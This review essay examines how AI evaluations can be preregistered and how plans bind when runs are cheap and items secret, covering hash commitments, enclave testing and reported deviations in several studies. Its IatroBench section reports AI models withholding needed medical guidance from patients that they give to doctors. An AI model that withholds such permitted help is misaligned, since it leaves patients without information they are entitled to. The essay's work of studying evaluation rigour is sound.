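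The evaluators run three repetitions of every prompt before starting the fourth and fifth, so if they have to cut the run short, they lose repetitions before they lose prompts. They use this order because a new prompt usually adds more information than another answer to an old one. The first three repetitions need 14,400 responses and the last two need 9,600. If the money runs out during the first three, the unfinished prompts are a random selection, so the evaluators can't accidentally drop all the long ones.

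Under the original cuts, the evaluators collected 8,640 responses from six models on 480 prompts. If every response costs the same, this rule would have let them run 360 prompts three times each on all eight models, keeping every comparison between models. For a study of rare failures, cutting models and keeping more prompts might be better. Either rule would prevent the evaluators from dropping a model because they disliked its results.

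The main outcome also has to remain valid after the cuts. Evaluators average the answers within each prompt first, so a prompt with five repetitions counts no more than one with three. The second outcome uses only the first three repetitions, so dropping the other two can't make the models look safer.

The rule for missing answers serves a similar purpose. An empty reply is not unsafe, but counting it as safe would let a bad connection raise a model's safety score. The evaluators still need to publish the number of missing answers, since a model might fail to reply more often on the prompts most likely to draw an unsafe answer.

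### Workload and discovery

A common objection is that registration takes too much work before a study has produced anything. Carro and colleagues reply that evaluators would have to do some of this work later anyway. Doing it early can also reveal that the test has too few items for the planned analysis, or none for an important ability, while there is still time to fix it. They acknowledge that PREP-Eval may need more resources than other approaches because evaluators document their work throughout the project, but they expect evaluators to offset some of this by reusing material and wasting less on badly designed tests.

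This reply is plausible, but neither proposal includes figures for the time that registration takes or saves. In the study by Hofman and colleagues, most students completed the second form more quickly and easily than the first. Several had struggled on the first form to commit to an exact way of handling the data. Making this commitment may be the most useful part of the work, since the students could otherwise have chosen a method after seeing how well each option performed.

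Vaccaro also accepts that a registered plan can require researchers to report an analysis they later consider inferior. They can still add a better one and explain why, so the drawback is usually a longer paper.

The other common objection is that researchers might explore less if they had to register a plan, and some important findings about AI models came from unplanned exploration. Both proposals allow exploration as long as researchers label it as exploratory. Vaccaro adds that a surprising result is more credible if researchers present it as a surprise and then confirm it in a registered follow-up study.

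One student interviewed by Hofman and colleagues worried that the forms would have ruled out an earlier project, which had produced important insights into how a type of AI model works. The student then realised that the project had been exploratory and wouldn't have needed registration.

This answers the objection to the rules, but not the worry about how people will apply them. If journals come to treat "exploratory" as meaning weak, researchers will have a reason to avoid the label or exploratory work itself. Vaccaro recommends that conferences and journals encourage or even require preregistration for experiments with AI agents, so how they treat exploratory papers would matter a good deal.

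A related complaint is that registration suits only studies that test a hypothesis. Many AI evaluations instead estimate a quantity, such as the rate of unsafe answers. Vaccaro replies that researchers can register the quantity, the method of estimating it and any threshold for a decision. The plan for the invented benchmark specifies these without predicting which model will do best.

### Where PREP-Eval does not fit

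Carro and colleagues warn that their protocol may be counterproductive in some cases. They exclude evaluations with very short timelines, purely exploratory analyses, and routine evaluations with settled methods, measures and decision criteria. They also consider the protocol less suitable for studies of how AI affects people, such as tests of whether access to a model helps someone do a task better than an internet search would. Researchers in psychology and the social sciences already have methods for such studies. The protocol may also leave out parts of the process that a large developer needs for its most advanced models.

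Carro and colleagues consider registration most valuable when people will use the results as evidence in audits and other high-stakes decisions, but the exception for short timelines could exempt some of these evaluations. For example, evaluators may have only days to run a safety test just before a model's release. They could prepare most of the plan in advance and fill in the model's name when they get access. According to Carro and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has reported that it uses pre-registration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality, so a tight deadline doesn't always rule it out.

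The exception for routine evaluations is easier to defend if a release definition already specifies the test. Even then, a short, dated note listing the models and number of attempts the evaluators have chosen would help readers.

### How much evidence of use there is

Some AI studies register their plans, including *IatroBench* and *Frontier Lag*, but there is little evidence of how well the new protocols work. PREP-Eval has six worked cases. Carro and colleagues adapted five from existing studies, estimating missing details such as timetables, and the sixth is hypothetical. The cases show that the protocol can describe many kinds of evaluation, but not whether evaluators would follow a registered plan or whether readers would learn more from the result.

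Evidence from psychology is encouraging but indirect. Vaccaro cites research in which preregistered studies tended to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, as one would expect if registration reduced selective reporting. But Hofman and colleagues caution that the researchers most willing to register may already be the most careful, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

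Adoption also appears to be very low. The Evaluation Cards project, which documents AI evaluations, found its preregistration field filled in for none of 635 benchmarks, according to *PRML: tamper-evident pre-commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a project page on the funding site Manifund. The page promotes a tool for making such plans checkable, so its author has an interest in pointing out the gap. Some studies using these benchmarks may also have been pre-registered, because a benchmark's documentation might not mention it.

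## How can a plan bind when runs are cheap and test items are secret?

Clinical researchers can't know how patients will respond before treating them, so if a plan predates the first treatment, nobody can have fitted it to the results. AI evaluators usually test a model that already exists and replies within seconds. They can run the evaluation on Monday and register a plan on Tuesday that correctly predicts the result, and nothing in the registry would reveal that the run came first.

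If evaluators publish test items in their plan, developers can train models on them, and a list of dangerous requests may help someone who wants to cause harm. But if the plan omits the items, readers can't check that the evaluators tested what they planned to.

### Is registration worthwhile when a run costs a dollar?

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, use language models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments, which they ran in minutes for a trivial amount of money. Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* quotes their case against registering such work. They argue that high fixed costs discourage researchers from trying many versions of a traditional experiment, but that the benefit of registration is hard to see when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds.

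Cheap runs help readers as well as researchers, because a sceptical reader can check whether a result holds for very little money. In one experiment, Horton and colleagues asked a model whether it is fair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. The model might have memorised the published study, so they repeated the question in ten languages, in ten new settings, and in ten versions that GPT-4 wrote to try to change the answer. They collected 2,400 answers for each check and provide software for repeating the experiments on almost any model.

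They also regard such simulations as closer to economic theory than to data, and expect experiments on people to confirm the findings. On that view, a false lead does little harm. A safety evaluation has no such second stage, because evaluators want to know how the model itself behaves.

Vaccaro, by contrast, argues that low costs make a registered plan more necessary. Recruiting people, paying them and getting ethical approval used to limit how many versions of an experiment researchers could try. Now that this limit has gone, a registered plan has to replace it. She points out that registers such as PROSPERO have wide support even though systematic reviewers can also reanalyse the existing literature at almost no cost. Conventional AI benchmarks are cheap to run too, but their fixed items and measures leave researchers less to vary.

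She thinks publishing the code is not enough. If researchers chose a prompt because it gave the result they wanted, anyone who reruns it will probably get the same result. Readers would have to try other prompts and models to discover the problem, and reviewers with deadlines rarely have time for that.

Vaccaro's argument is the more convincing one for short question-and-answer tests. It is weaker for evaluations that cost thousands of dollars a run, because the price still limits how many runs researchers can try.

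### One experiment in 2,430 versions

Specification search means trying many prompts, models or settings and reporting the one that gives the wanted result. Vaccaro simulated anchoring to show how much freedom this gives researchers. Anchoring is people's tendency to make estimates closer to a number they have just seen. For example, people who have just considered whether a river is longer than 5,000 km will usually guess a greater length than people who considered whether it is longer than 500 km.

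She combined every option for six choices that researchers would have to make.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | 9, from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families |
| System prompt | 3: a human-like persona, an incentive, or none |
| Distance of the anchor | 3: high, medium or low |
| How the question presents the anchor | 3: as a comparison, embedded in the text, or incidentally |
| Estimation question | 5 |
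| Outlying answers | 2: keep or exclude |

This gives 2,430 versions. At a dollar and 30 seconds each, a researcher could run them one after another in about 20 hours for $2,430.

For each version, she calculated an index that is zero when the anchor has no effect and positive when it pulls the estimate towards it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, where the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1. A researcher could select three models from different families and report consistent, human-like anchoring in all of them. This would look like a careful robustness check, even though most of the other versions gave different results.

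Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and makes no claim about whether language models show anchoring. The 2,430 figure overstates the number of separate experiments. Researchers can apply both outlier rules to the same answers, so there are at most 1,215 sets of answers. The highest and lowest of so many noisy results would be some distance apart even if none of the choices mattered, so the range alone doesn't show how much of the variation comes from the choices.

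### How much a search adds to a score

If evaluators try several equally good wordings of a prompt and report only the highest score, luck alone can produce a useful gain. Suppose a benchmark has 200 items and a model's true score is 50%. The standard error, which measures how far a measured score typically differs from the true score by chance, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points.

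| Variants tried | Average score of the best one | Excess over the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0 points |
| 2 | 52.0% | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 54.1% | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 55.4% | 5.4 points |
| 20 | 56.6% | 6.6 points |
| 100 | 58.9% | 8.9 points |

The excess is the standard error multiplied by the average maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.54 for ten draws. The first ten variants add 5.4 points, and the next 90 add only 3.4 more. Evaluators who want a low score, for instance on a test of dangerous capability, can lower it by the same 5.4 points by reporting the worst of ten variants.

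These figures assume that the variants' scores are independent, as they would be if each variant had its own fresh set of 200 items. In practice, evaluators give every variant the same items. If the set happens to be easy, all the scores rise together, which doesn't put any variant ahead. Picking the highest scorer therefore exploits only the luck that the variants don't share.

For example, suppose the model has a 90% chance of solving each item in one half of the benchmark and a 10% chance in the other half. Its true score is still 50%, but most answers are predictable, and the best of ten variants scores only about 3.3 points too high. In general, a correlation of ρ between the variants' scores multiplies the excess by √(1 − ρ). Here ρ is 0.64. If the evaluators also average five repetitions of every item, the excess falls to about 1.5 points.

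Prompts can also differ in quality, so evaluators may have good reason to look for the best one. But the chosen prompt's score partly reflects luck unless they choose it using separate practice items, as METR does when choosing harnesses.

The pilot history in Vaccaro's template lets readers account for any searching done in pilot runs, but only if researchers report those runs honestly. A plan would bind more firmly if evaluators could not see the result before writing it.

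### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers develop their prompts and settings on current models, then register the whole procedure along with a rule that defines which future models are eligible. The confirmatory test uses the first eligible model released after the registration.

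Nobody outside the developer can have searched for a prompt that gives the wanted result on that model. Researchers might still register a prompt that worked on an older model, so the protection also depends on how often such prompts also work on newer models.

The eligibility rule has to be precise, or researchers could reject an inconvenient model after seeing its answers. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families and setting thresholds, such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. Someone else should be able to tell from the rule whether a new release qualifies. Researchers also say in advance how many unusable answers would make them drop a model and move to the next.

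To test the idea, the team used two tasks with known answers. In the first, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by people or AI. The team treated all the reviews as human-written because they predate widely available language models. In the second, models judged which day was lower in calories in 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. Nobody had tried to change the participants' diets, so the second day should be lower about half the time.

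The team tried 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some configurations used slanted instructions, such as a hint that polished wording suggests AI. Others changed only the randomness of the output or put ten items in one prompt. When a configuration produced a false finding on one model, the team checked whether it did so again on the next model to give usable answers.

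| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 0% written by AI | Second day lower in 50% of pairs |
| Threshold for a false finding | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| False findings that the team could follow up | 23 | 44 |
| Did not recur on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| 95% interval for that share | 54% to 88% | 58% to 84% |

Fourteen of the models came out before the team registered its own plan on 25 March 2026. The first eligible release after that was Grok 4.20, six days later. Seven configurations had produced false findings on the last model before registration. On Grok 4.20, only one of them did, a high-temperature setting in the diary task.

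Many of the false findings in the diary task may have been luck. A set of 100 fair coin tosses will produce at least 53 heads about 31% of the time. Only two of the 44 false findings reached 59%, the level at which a conventional test on 100 pairs would report an effect. About 24% of usable diary results reached 53%, and 27% of the false findings recurred, so success on one model barely predicted success on the next. In the peer-review task, 12% of usable results reached 53% but 26% of false findings recurred, which suggests that some misleading configurations carried over between models. Researchers can exploit either luck or a slanted prompt by searching, and the protocol guards against both.

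The registered test also had a small irregularity. The count of seven starts from GPT-5.4, which was not on the registered list of pilot models because it had come out shortly before. Thomas and colleagues disclose this and say it doesn't affect the confirmatory analysis. It doesn't seem to have made the result look better either. If the count starts from the previous release, GPT-5.3 Chat, five configurations produced false findings, and none did so on Grok 4.20.

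A determined researcher could register the configuration with the most extreme result on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far. Even then, the protocol blocked at least 60% of false findings. With models from a single provider it blocked at least half, though the numbers were small. The team also planted real effects of different sizes in the diary data. Tests on the next model detected these about as often as repeat tests on the same model, so the protocol wasn't blocking false findings simply by rejecting everything.

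Waiting for a newer model without registering a plan would not work as well. Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false finding with at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher free to search the configurations could have found it. The registration prevents that search but requires a median wait of about ten days.

The evidence comes from two tasks with two possible answers each, and Thomas and colleagues don't claim that the same rates would apply to longer answers or other kinds of analysis. The protocol also suits research questions that can be studied with any good model, but safety evaluators often need to evaluate one particular model before its release. The developer's staff can run that model long before the public can, so a registration dated before the release doesn't show that they wrote the plan without seeing results.

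If the developer documents when it first gave outside evaluators access to a model, a plan they registered before that day has much the same protection as one for a future model, provided they had no access to an earlier version. The eight models in the invented safety benchmark example are already available, so its evaluators could use the protocol only by adding a ninth.

### Why some items have to stay secret

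Benchmark makers can publish some items and keep the rest secret. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private prompts for the official test in each language. Developers can practise on the public prompts but can't search for a configuration that does well on the private ones.

Test items on hazardous subjects are also often kept secret. The data company Scale AI worked with a US government centre to build DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help with legitimate or harmful work. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that it was essential to hold the data back because models overfit to widely distributed tests.

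Evaluators can usually publish most of a plan, including the number of items, the models, the repetitions, the settings and the planned analyses, without revealing any test questions. If a public plan specifies 600 prompts and the report covers 480, readers can see that fewer prompts were used. But they need evidence about the secret prompt file to tell whether all 480 came from the original 600 or whether the evaluators replaced some after seeing the answers.

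### Committing to a hidden file

A commitment is a published fingerprint of a document, which can later be used to prove that the document existed when the fingerprint was published and has not changed since. For the invented benchmark, it would work as follows.

1. The evaluators put the full plan and all 600 prompts into one file.
2. They generate a salt, which is a long random number, and add it to the beginning of the file.
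3. They compute a hash of the result with a standard function such as SHA-256. The hash is 64 characters long, whatever the size of the file.
4. They publish the hash in a registry that records the date, and store the salted file somewhere safe.
5. They run the evaluation.
6. They give the salted file to readers, or to an auditor if the prompts must remain secret. The recipient computes the hash again and compares it with the published one.

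If the file's hash matches the published one, the evaluators can't have changed the file since they published the hash, because nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. The evaluators have to keep the exact original, since even an altered line break would make the check fail.

The salt prevents a developer from uncovering a plan's secrets by guessing, because the developer would also have to guess the random number. Suppose the only secret is which of 50 known test sets the evaluators will use. Without a salt, the developer could hash the plan with each of the 50 names and see which result matches the published hash.

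With a single hash, the evaluators must reveal the whole file or nothing. They could instead publish a separate salted hash for each prompt, which would let them reveal some prompts and keep the rest secret. An auditor could pick 20 of the 600 hashes at random and ask for the prompts and the recorded answers. If the evaluators had quietly dropped 120 prompts, the chance that all 20 picks would miss them would be about 1%. The auditor would still need some assurance that the answers were genuine.

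Commitments don't stop evaluators from choosing among plans after seeing the results. Evaluators could write ten plans with different prompt wordings, publish a hash of each, run them all, and reveal only the plan with the highest score. Under the earlier assumptions, this selection would again add about 5.4 points to the reported score. The revealed plan would pass every check, and the other nine hashes would look like meaningless strings.

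The same trick works with ordinary private registrations. Thomas and colleagues note that the registration site AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicates, while OSF makes registrations public after a period of secrecy. Only OSF's approach would help with hashes, because AsPredicted has to read the plans to find duplicates, and two plans that differ by one word have completely different hashes.

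A registry could close most of the gap by numbering every commitment a team makes and publishing the list. Readers who saw plan 7 of 10 would know to ask about the other nine. The registry could also require the team to open each commitment, at least to an auditor, or explain by a set date why it had abandoned the plan. A team could still use a second registry or a colleague's account, so the registry would need to check identities, and evaluators would need to agree on where to register.

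Publishing the non-secret parts of the plan in plain text also helps. A team that wanted ten versions would then have to file ten almost identical public plans, which would be hard to explain.

Even a single commitment doesn't show when the evaluators first ran the test. They could have searched for a good prompt before computing the hash, just as they could before an ordinary registration.

### Giving the plan to someone else

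Evaluators can instead deposit the full plan and test items with a trusted third party, which PREP-Eval allows. Unlike a registry that holds only a hash, the third party can read what it receives. It can count the prompts, notice if the same team has deposited several versions, and compare the plan with the final report. If the evaluators replaced 50 difficult prompts with easier ones, the third party could tell readers about the change without publishing any of the prompts.

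Readers have to trust that the third party is honest, competent, and independent of the evaluators and the developer. It also holds another copy of the prompts, which someone could steal or leak. Unless it controls access to the model or the items, it doesn't know what the evaluators ran before the deposit or what they left out of the report.

Deposit also doesn't guarantee that test items stay secret once the test begins. A developer normally runs its model on its own servers, so evaluators have to send their prompts there. The developer can promise, even by contract, not to record them, but evaluators can't easily check. If the developer gives evaluators the model instead, it risks losing valuable intellectual property.

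### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which outside evaluators tested a Gemini model without seeing its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), while Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

Both sides relied on an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The hardware can also produce an attestation, cryptographic evidence of the software running inside. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, its open-source software managed the submission, approval and execution of each side's confidential code and data.

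Two pilots tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In the first, AVERI, an organisation that works on independent AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons. In the second, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a technical paper on the project, describes the first pilot in more detail. Google loaded the weights into an enclave with an Nvidia H100 processor. The prompts came from an AILuminate reserve set that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical weapons. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff grade them.

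OpenMined reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had already tried the software in 2024, but with the old public model GPT-2 and public biology questions, so neither risked exposing real secrets.

Isaac and colleagues present the pilot mainly as a way to keep test items from leaking and protect sensitive data. A comparison with the other methods shows that its guarantees about scope are narrower.

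| Method | What it can prove about scope | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Salted hash in a registry | The plan and items that the evaluators reveal existed unchanged on that date | Whether they committed to other plans, and what they ran |
| Deposit with a third party | The planned scope and whether the report matches it, if readers trust the third party | Whether there were earlier runs, unreported runs or plans held elsewhere |
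| Double-blind test, as in the pilot | Which software handled the model and the prompts inside the enclave | Whether the prompts and number of runs match an earlier plan, and whether the evaluators published every result |

AVERI could have run only half of its prompts, or run them all three times and reported the best result, without breaking the enclave's confidentiality. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it did either, but readers would need a dated plan and a record of the runs to rule out both.

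An enclave could produce that record. Before a test, the evaluators would publish a salted hash of their prompts and a plain-text plan stating the number of repetitions. Software in the enclave would check the prompts against the hash, count the runs and sign a log, which the evaluators would publish with the results. Readers could then check whether the evaluators had run all 600 prompts five times, without seeing the prompts.

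For an unreleased model, this arrangement would also prevent uncounted trial runs. The evaluators don't have the weights and the developer doesn't have the prompts, so they can run the evaluation only in the enclave, where the log would count every attempt. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was already available to the public, so evaluators could have tried their prompts on it beforehand through the ordinary service, though this would have revealed the prompts to Google.

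## What changes of scope have AI evaluations reported?

AI evaluators have reported dropping models, scoring only part of their data, skipping planned checks and rewriting their scoring software partway through. Readers usually learn of such changes from the evaluators, because nobody else keeps a record of the runs.

The studies in this section are not a representative sample. Three of them list in detail how they departed from a plan that the researchers say they wrote beforehand, and two of those three have the same first author. The studies in this section can show what happens to a result when its scope changes, but not how often this happens.

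### A safety benchmark that scored 7% of its main run

*IatroBench*, by the physician David Gringras, tests whether AI models withhold medical information that a patient needs. In one scenario, a patient whose psychiatrist has retired has ten days' supply of the sedative alprazolam left and asks how to reduce the dose safely. In the matching scenario, a psychiatrist asks about the same case. The benchmark has 60 scenarios, made up of 22 such pairs and 16 single scenarios. Gringras ran each scenario ten times on each of six models, for a total of 3,600 responses.

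Each response gets an omission score from 0 to 4, where 4 means the model refused to engage at all. Gringras subtracts the score for the doctor's version from the score for the patient's version. A positive difference means the model left out more when it answered the patient.

Gemini 3 Flash scored every response with a general rubric. Claude Opus 4.6 did a more detailed "structured evaluation", which checks a response against six to eight critical actions that Gringras listed for each scenario. The structured scores are the study's main measure. Gringras registered a plan to produce one for every response in the main run, but produced 245.

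| Registered | Run |
|---|---|
| Structured scores for all 3,600 main-run responses | 245 (7%) |
| No pilot data in the analyses | 540 of the 785 structured scores come from a pilot |
| No system prompt | "You are a helpful AI assistant." |
| The same temperature for every model | GPT-5.2 at its default temperature |
| A separate test of the gap for each model | The same tests, plus one for five models together |
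| A statistical test for two different kinds of omission | A description of three patterns |
| A check of the structured scores against physicians' scores | Not run |

An appendix lists these changes next to the registered plan, hypothesis by hypothesis, with little explanation. The temperature change was unavoidable because GPT-5.2 doesn't accept a temperature setting. The figure of 245 comes from scoring each model's first response to 42 scenarios, minus seven GPT-5.2 responses missing because of usage limits. Gringras doesn't explain why he scored only the first of the ten responses, though cost is a plausible reason.

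### Which of its conclusions the changes affect

Researchers usually keep pilot data out of the final analysis because they may have formed their hypotheses while looking at it. In this study, the pilot supplied all the structured scores for the other 18 scenarios, more than two-thirds of the total.

In *IatroBench*, the average gap is +0.365 for the eight pairs scored in the pilot and +0.386 for the 14 pairs scored in the main run. The paper reports these figures to compare pairs that share a reference answer with pairs that don't, but that split happens to match the one between pilot and main run. The gap is present in the main-run pairs alone, so the pilot data did not create it. However, the main-run figure comes from a single response per model and scenario, so the result for any one pair could easily change in a rerun.

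When the structured evaluation found an omission, Gemini 3 Flash scored the same response as having none in 84% of cases in the pilot and 91% in the main run.

The added statistical test needs more care because it produced the headline result. Gringras averaged the gap across five models, leaving out GPT-5.2, and tested whether the average was above zero over the 22 pairs (p = 0.003). The registered plan included only a separate test for each model. All five gaps are positive, but only those for Claude Opus, Llama 4 and DeepSeek are statistically significant after the planned correction for multiple tests. The registered tests don't establish a gap for Gemini 3 Pro or Mistral Large.

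The missing check against physicians does the most damage, because the two scorers disagree about which models withhold information.

| Average gap | Structured evaluation by Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Five models together | +0.38 | +0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.65 | +0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.38 | +0.83 |

According to the structured evaluation, Claude Opus treats patients and doctors most differently. According to Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus hardly treats them differently, and most of the overall gap comes from Llama 4. Claude Opus also scored its own responses in the structured evaluation. Gringras had planned to compare the structured scores with physicians' scores and to revise the scoring instructions if agreement fell below a kappa of 0.60.

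Two physicians, one of them Gringras, graded 100 responses from the main run, but they used Gemini 3 Flash's rubric. They agreed with Gemini 3 Flash at least about as well as they agreed with each other. Because the first cut had left only 7% of the main run with structured scores, just seven of the 100 responses had one, too few for the planned check.

On those seven responses, the structured evaluation gave an average omission score of 1.43, while the physicians gave 0.14 and 0.00. The gap is large, but the rubrics differ. Under the rubric the physicians used, a response can't score above 1 if it gives the user at least one workable next step, such as going to an emergency department. The structured evaluation has no such limit. Because of this difference and the small sample, the scores can't show which scorer is right.

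Both scorers' results therefore support the overall finding that models tell patients less than doctors. The claim that Claude Opus is the clearest case depends on scores that Claude Opus gave itself, which no physician has properly checked.

*IatroBench* also reports that models were 13.1 percentage points more likely to cover a critical action for a doctor than for a patient if the action conflicted with their safety training, such as giving a schedule for reducing the drug. For other critical actions, the difference was only 1.7 points. A scorer that was simply harsher on answers to patients would have widened both gaps, so the contrast is some evidence against that explanation. But all of this evidence comes from the pilot data that Gringras had promised to exclude, and it covers only eight pairs of scenarios. An analysis that treats each pair as one observation gives p = 0.07.

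The extra system prompt is probably less important. Both versions of a scenario had the same prompt, so it can't easily explain a difference between them, though it might have made the difference larger or smaller. Gringras has no responses without the prompt, so readers can't measure its effect.

### Blank answers and lost records

In the paired scenarios, 73 of GPT-5.2's 220 responses to doctors were blank, but none of its 220 responses to patients were. If a blank counts as the worst possible omission, GPT-5.2 appears to withhold more from doctors, with a gap of −0.52. Readers can instead follow Gringras's registered plan, which excludes blanks and gives a gap of +0.41, in line with the other models.

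Almost all the blank responses had used up the 2,048 tokens that the study allowed. GPT-5.2 may have spent them before it wrote any visible text, or a content filter may have removed the answer. Gringras did not save the information needed to tell which happened. A higher limit might have changed this result, though the limit was not a deviation.

He also did not keep the full records for the 245 main-run responses with structured scores. A table still lists their omission scores, so readers can recalculate the gaps. But they can't recalculate the results on harmful statements, including the finding that four of the six models stayed at or below the target average of 0.5. They also can't recalculate an overall comparison of critical actions that found no significant difference.

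Combining a pilot with a main run led to a further error. In earlier versions of the paper, Gringras matched the structured scores from the pilot with Gemini 3 Flash's scores for different responses from the main run. Agreement between the two scorers was close to zero in those versions (a kappa of 0.045, then 0.066) and is even lower after the correction (0.014). The conclusion did not change, but a reader who quotes the kappa from an earlier version would be quoting agreement between scores for different responses.

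### A fallback written in advance

Researchers can state in their plan which claims they will drop if they have to cut part of a study. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) used such a rule in *Auditing the Audit* when they dropped a human check from a study of five AI safety benchmarks.

They wanted to know whether a benchmark score changes when it should. They made three kinds of edit to 200 items from each benchmark. Edits to the format or the wording should leave a model's score alone, while edits to the substance, such as turning a toxic statement into a harmless one, should normally change it. They then calculated a ratio:

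ratio = change after edits to substance / larger of the changes after edits to format and wording

On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen-2.5-7B has a first figure of 1.00 and a second of 0.077, a ratio of about 13. The formula sets a minimum of 0.01 for the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Li and colleagues had planned a human audit that would support stronger claims about what their "Construct Sensitivity Ratio" measures. When they cut the audit, they followed the fallback in their plan by renaming the measure "Contrast Selectivity Ratio" and withdrawing every claim that needed the audit. The ratio measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a model's move from a right answer to a wrong one after an edit counts as much as a move in the direction the edit calls for.

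The new name is accurate, and readers can see exactly what the study left out. The list of deviations doesn't include a reason for the cut, and the fallback did not require one. Readers need the reason less, though, when the researchers have already dropped the claims that depended on the missing work.

Li and colleagues planned to test three models but dropped Llama-3.1-8B, which reduced the study from 15 combinations of model and benchmark to ten. Their fallback plan did not cover dropping a model, and they explain the change only as an "author decision". They made the decision after running Llama through their original software and before rerunning the study with corrected software, so they could have seen some of Llama's results.

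This would be a serious weakness in a paper that ranked models, but it matters less here because the researchers draw no conclusion about the quality of any benchmark and say that two models can't represent a whole class. They still use one of the old Llama results to illustrate a statistical error, and they state that it comes from outside the final set of models.

### Repairs that changed the results

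Li and colleagues also found errors in their own software after registering the plan. On CrowS-Pairs, which tests for social stereotypes, the software had marked the more stereotyped sentence in each pair as the correct answer. The model Mistral-7B's score of 0.99, which looked like almost perfect fairness, meant that it had chosen the stereotype nearly every time.

The researchers introduced another error while repairing the first version. For ToxiGen, a test of whether models recognise toxic statements, the new software looked for two possible answers among the model's 50 most probable next words or word fragments. Usually neither was there, so the software defaulted to the same answer for every item. Edits to format and wording therefore appeared to have exactly zero effect. They noticed the error only when they inspected the underlying probabilities.

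After the repairs, seven of the ten combinations of model and benchmark had a different verdict. The plan called for the original software, but keeping to it would have meant publishing results that the team knew to be wrong. The team labelled as exploratory all analyses done after it discovered the later errors.

None of the ten combinations could have reached "confirmatory" status, because that status requires six checks and the team had not fully implemented two of them. Two combinations passed the checks that were in operation and counted as exploratory. The other eight failed a numerical check, had an unvalidated scorer, or did not suit the ratio.

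The plan is dated 19 April 2026, with an amendment dated three days later. Readers can't open it yet because Li and colleagues withheld the file for anonymous peer review, promising to release it later. The paper prints the identifier that a version control system gave to the entry containing the plan. This identifier works like the hash in a commitment, but it doesn't confirm the April dates, because users can set the dates of their own entries.

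### A stopping rule that did not stop the study

*Frontier Lag*, which Gringras wrote with Misha Salahshoor, examines how far the AI models tested in academic papers lag behind the best model available at the time. The researchers found 18,574 relevant papers and used an AI model to extract what each one had tested. The scope of their study, like that of an AI evaluation, therefore includes a choice of model, a set of inputs and a check against human judgement.

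One study had registered OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini for the extraction but switched to a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which cost about 7% as much per token and allowed the study to cover more papers. To check that the switch was reasonable, the study compared the replacement with other AI models and with human coders.

For the human check, two people read a sample of papers, and the plan required a kappa of at least 0.80 for their agreement on which model each paper mainly tested. If agreement was lower, the researchers were supposed to stop, revise the coding rules and have two people test them again. The final kappa was 0.681, but the researchers had calculated 0.896 when they first applied the rule, so they continued. They later revised the coding rules but did not repeat the test with two coders.

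The researchers also did not enforce a second stopping rule, which required three AI models to agree exactly on which model was a paper's main one for at least 80% of papers. They agreed on 79.2%, and agreement rises to 85.1% under the final analysis's rule for choosing the main model. This agreement matters because the size of a paper's lag depends on which model counts as its main one.

In *Frontier Lag*, an independent third reviewer was supposed to settle the coders' remaining disagreements. Instead, an AI model settled them under the direction of Gringras, one of the two coders. One of the paper's main findings is that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about "AI" in general when the study tested particular models. The paper reports that this figure would be 50.2% using one coder's labels and 58.6% using the other's, so the finding that about half of abstracts do this doesn't depend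 on the AI model's decisions.

### An addition that weakened the headline

Gringras and Salahshoor planned to extract data only from abstracts but later added the full text of 4,766 papers that had a machine-readable file. An addition like this gives researchers a second version of each result to choose from, even though it removes nothing from the original plan.

Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 2.2% of abstracts stated whether the mode was on, compared with 21.2% of full texts. The researchers kept the abstract figure as the registered result and reported the full-text figure as secondary. They had also registered that a rate above 50% would refute their claim of poor disclosure. Both figures are well below that threshold, so neither refutes the claim, though the full-text figure indicates a smaller problem.

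The full texts make a larger difference to the main finding. Researchers rarely say when they tested a model, so *Frontier Lag* normally assumes that they did so 180 days before publication. Under this assumption, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available, on an index where GPT-5 scores 150. Among the 746 papers that stated a test date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points.

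These papers may differ from the rest, since researchers who record the date may also choose newer models. The assumed date could also account for some of the difference. Assuming a delay of 365 days instead of 180 lowers the median to 3.83 points. The gap is positive under every assumption tested, so it is much more certain that papers lag behind than by how much.

Several planned analyses are missing. One needed the price of every model on every test date from 2022 to 2026, but the researchers had only some costs from April 2026. They ran a planned test of whether papers with negative conclusions lag further behind than those with positive ones, and found no significant difference. But they left out two registered variables, the authors' type of institution and the type of publication venue, because the final dataset contained neither.

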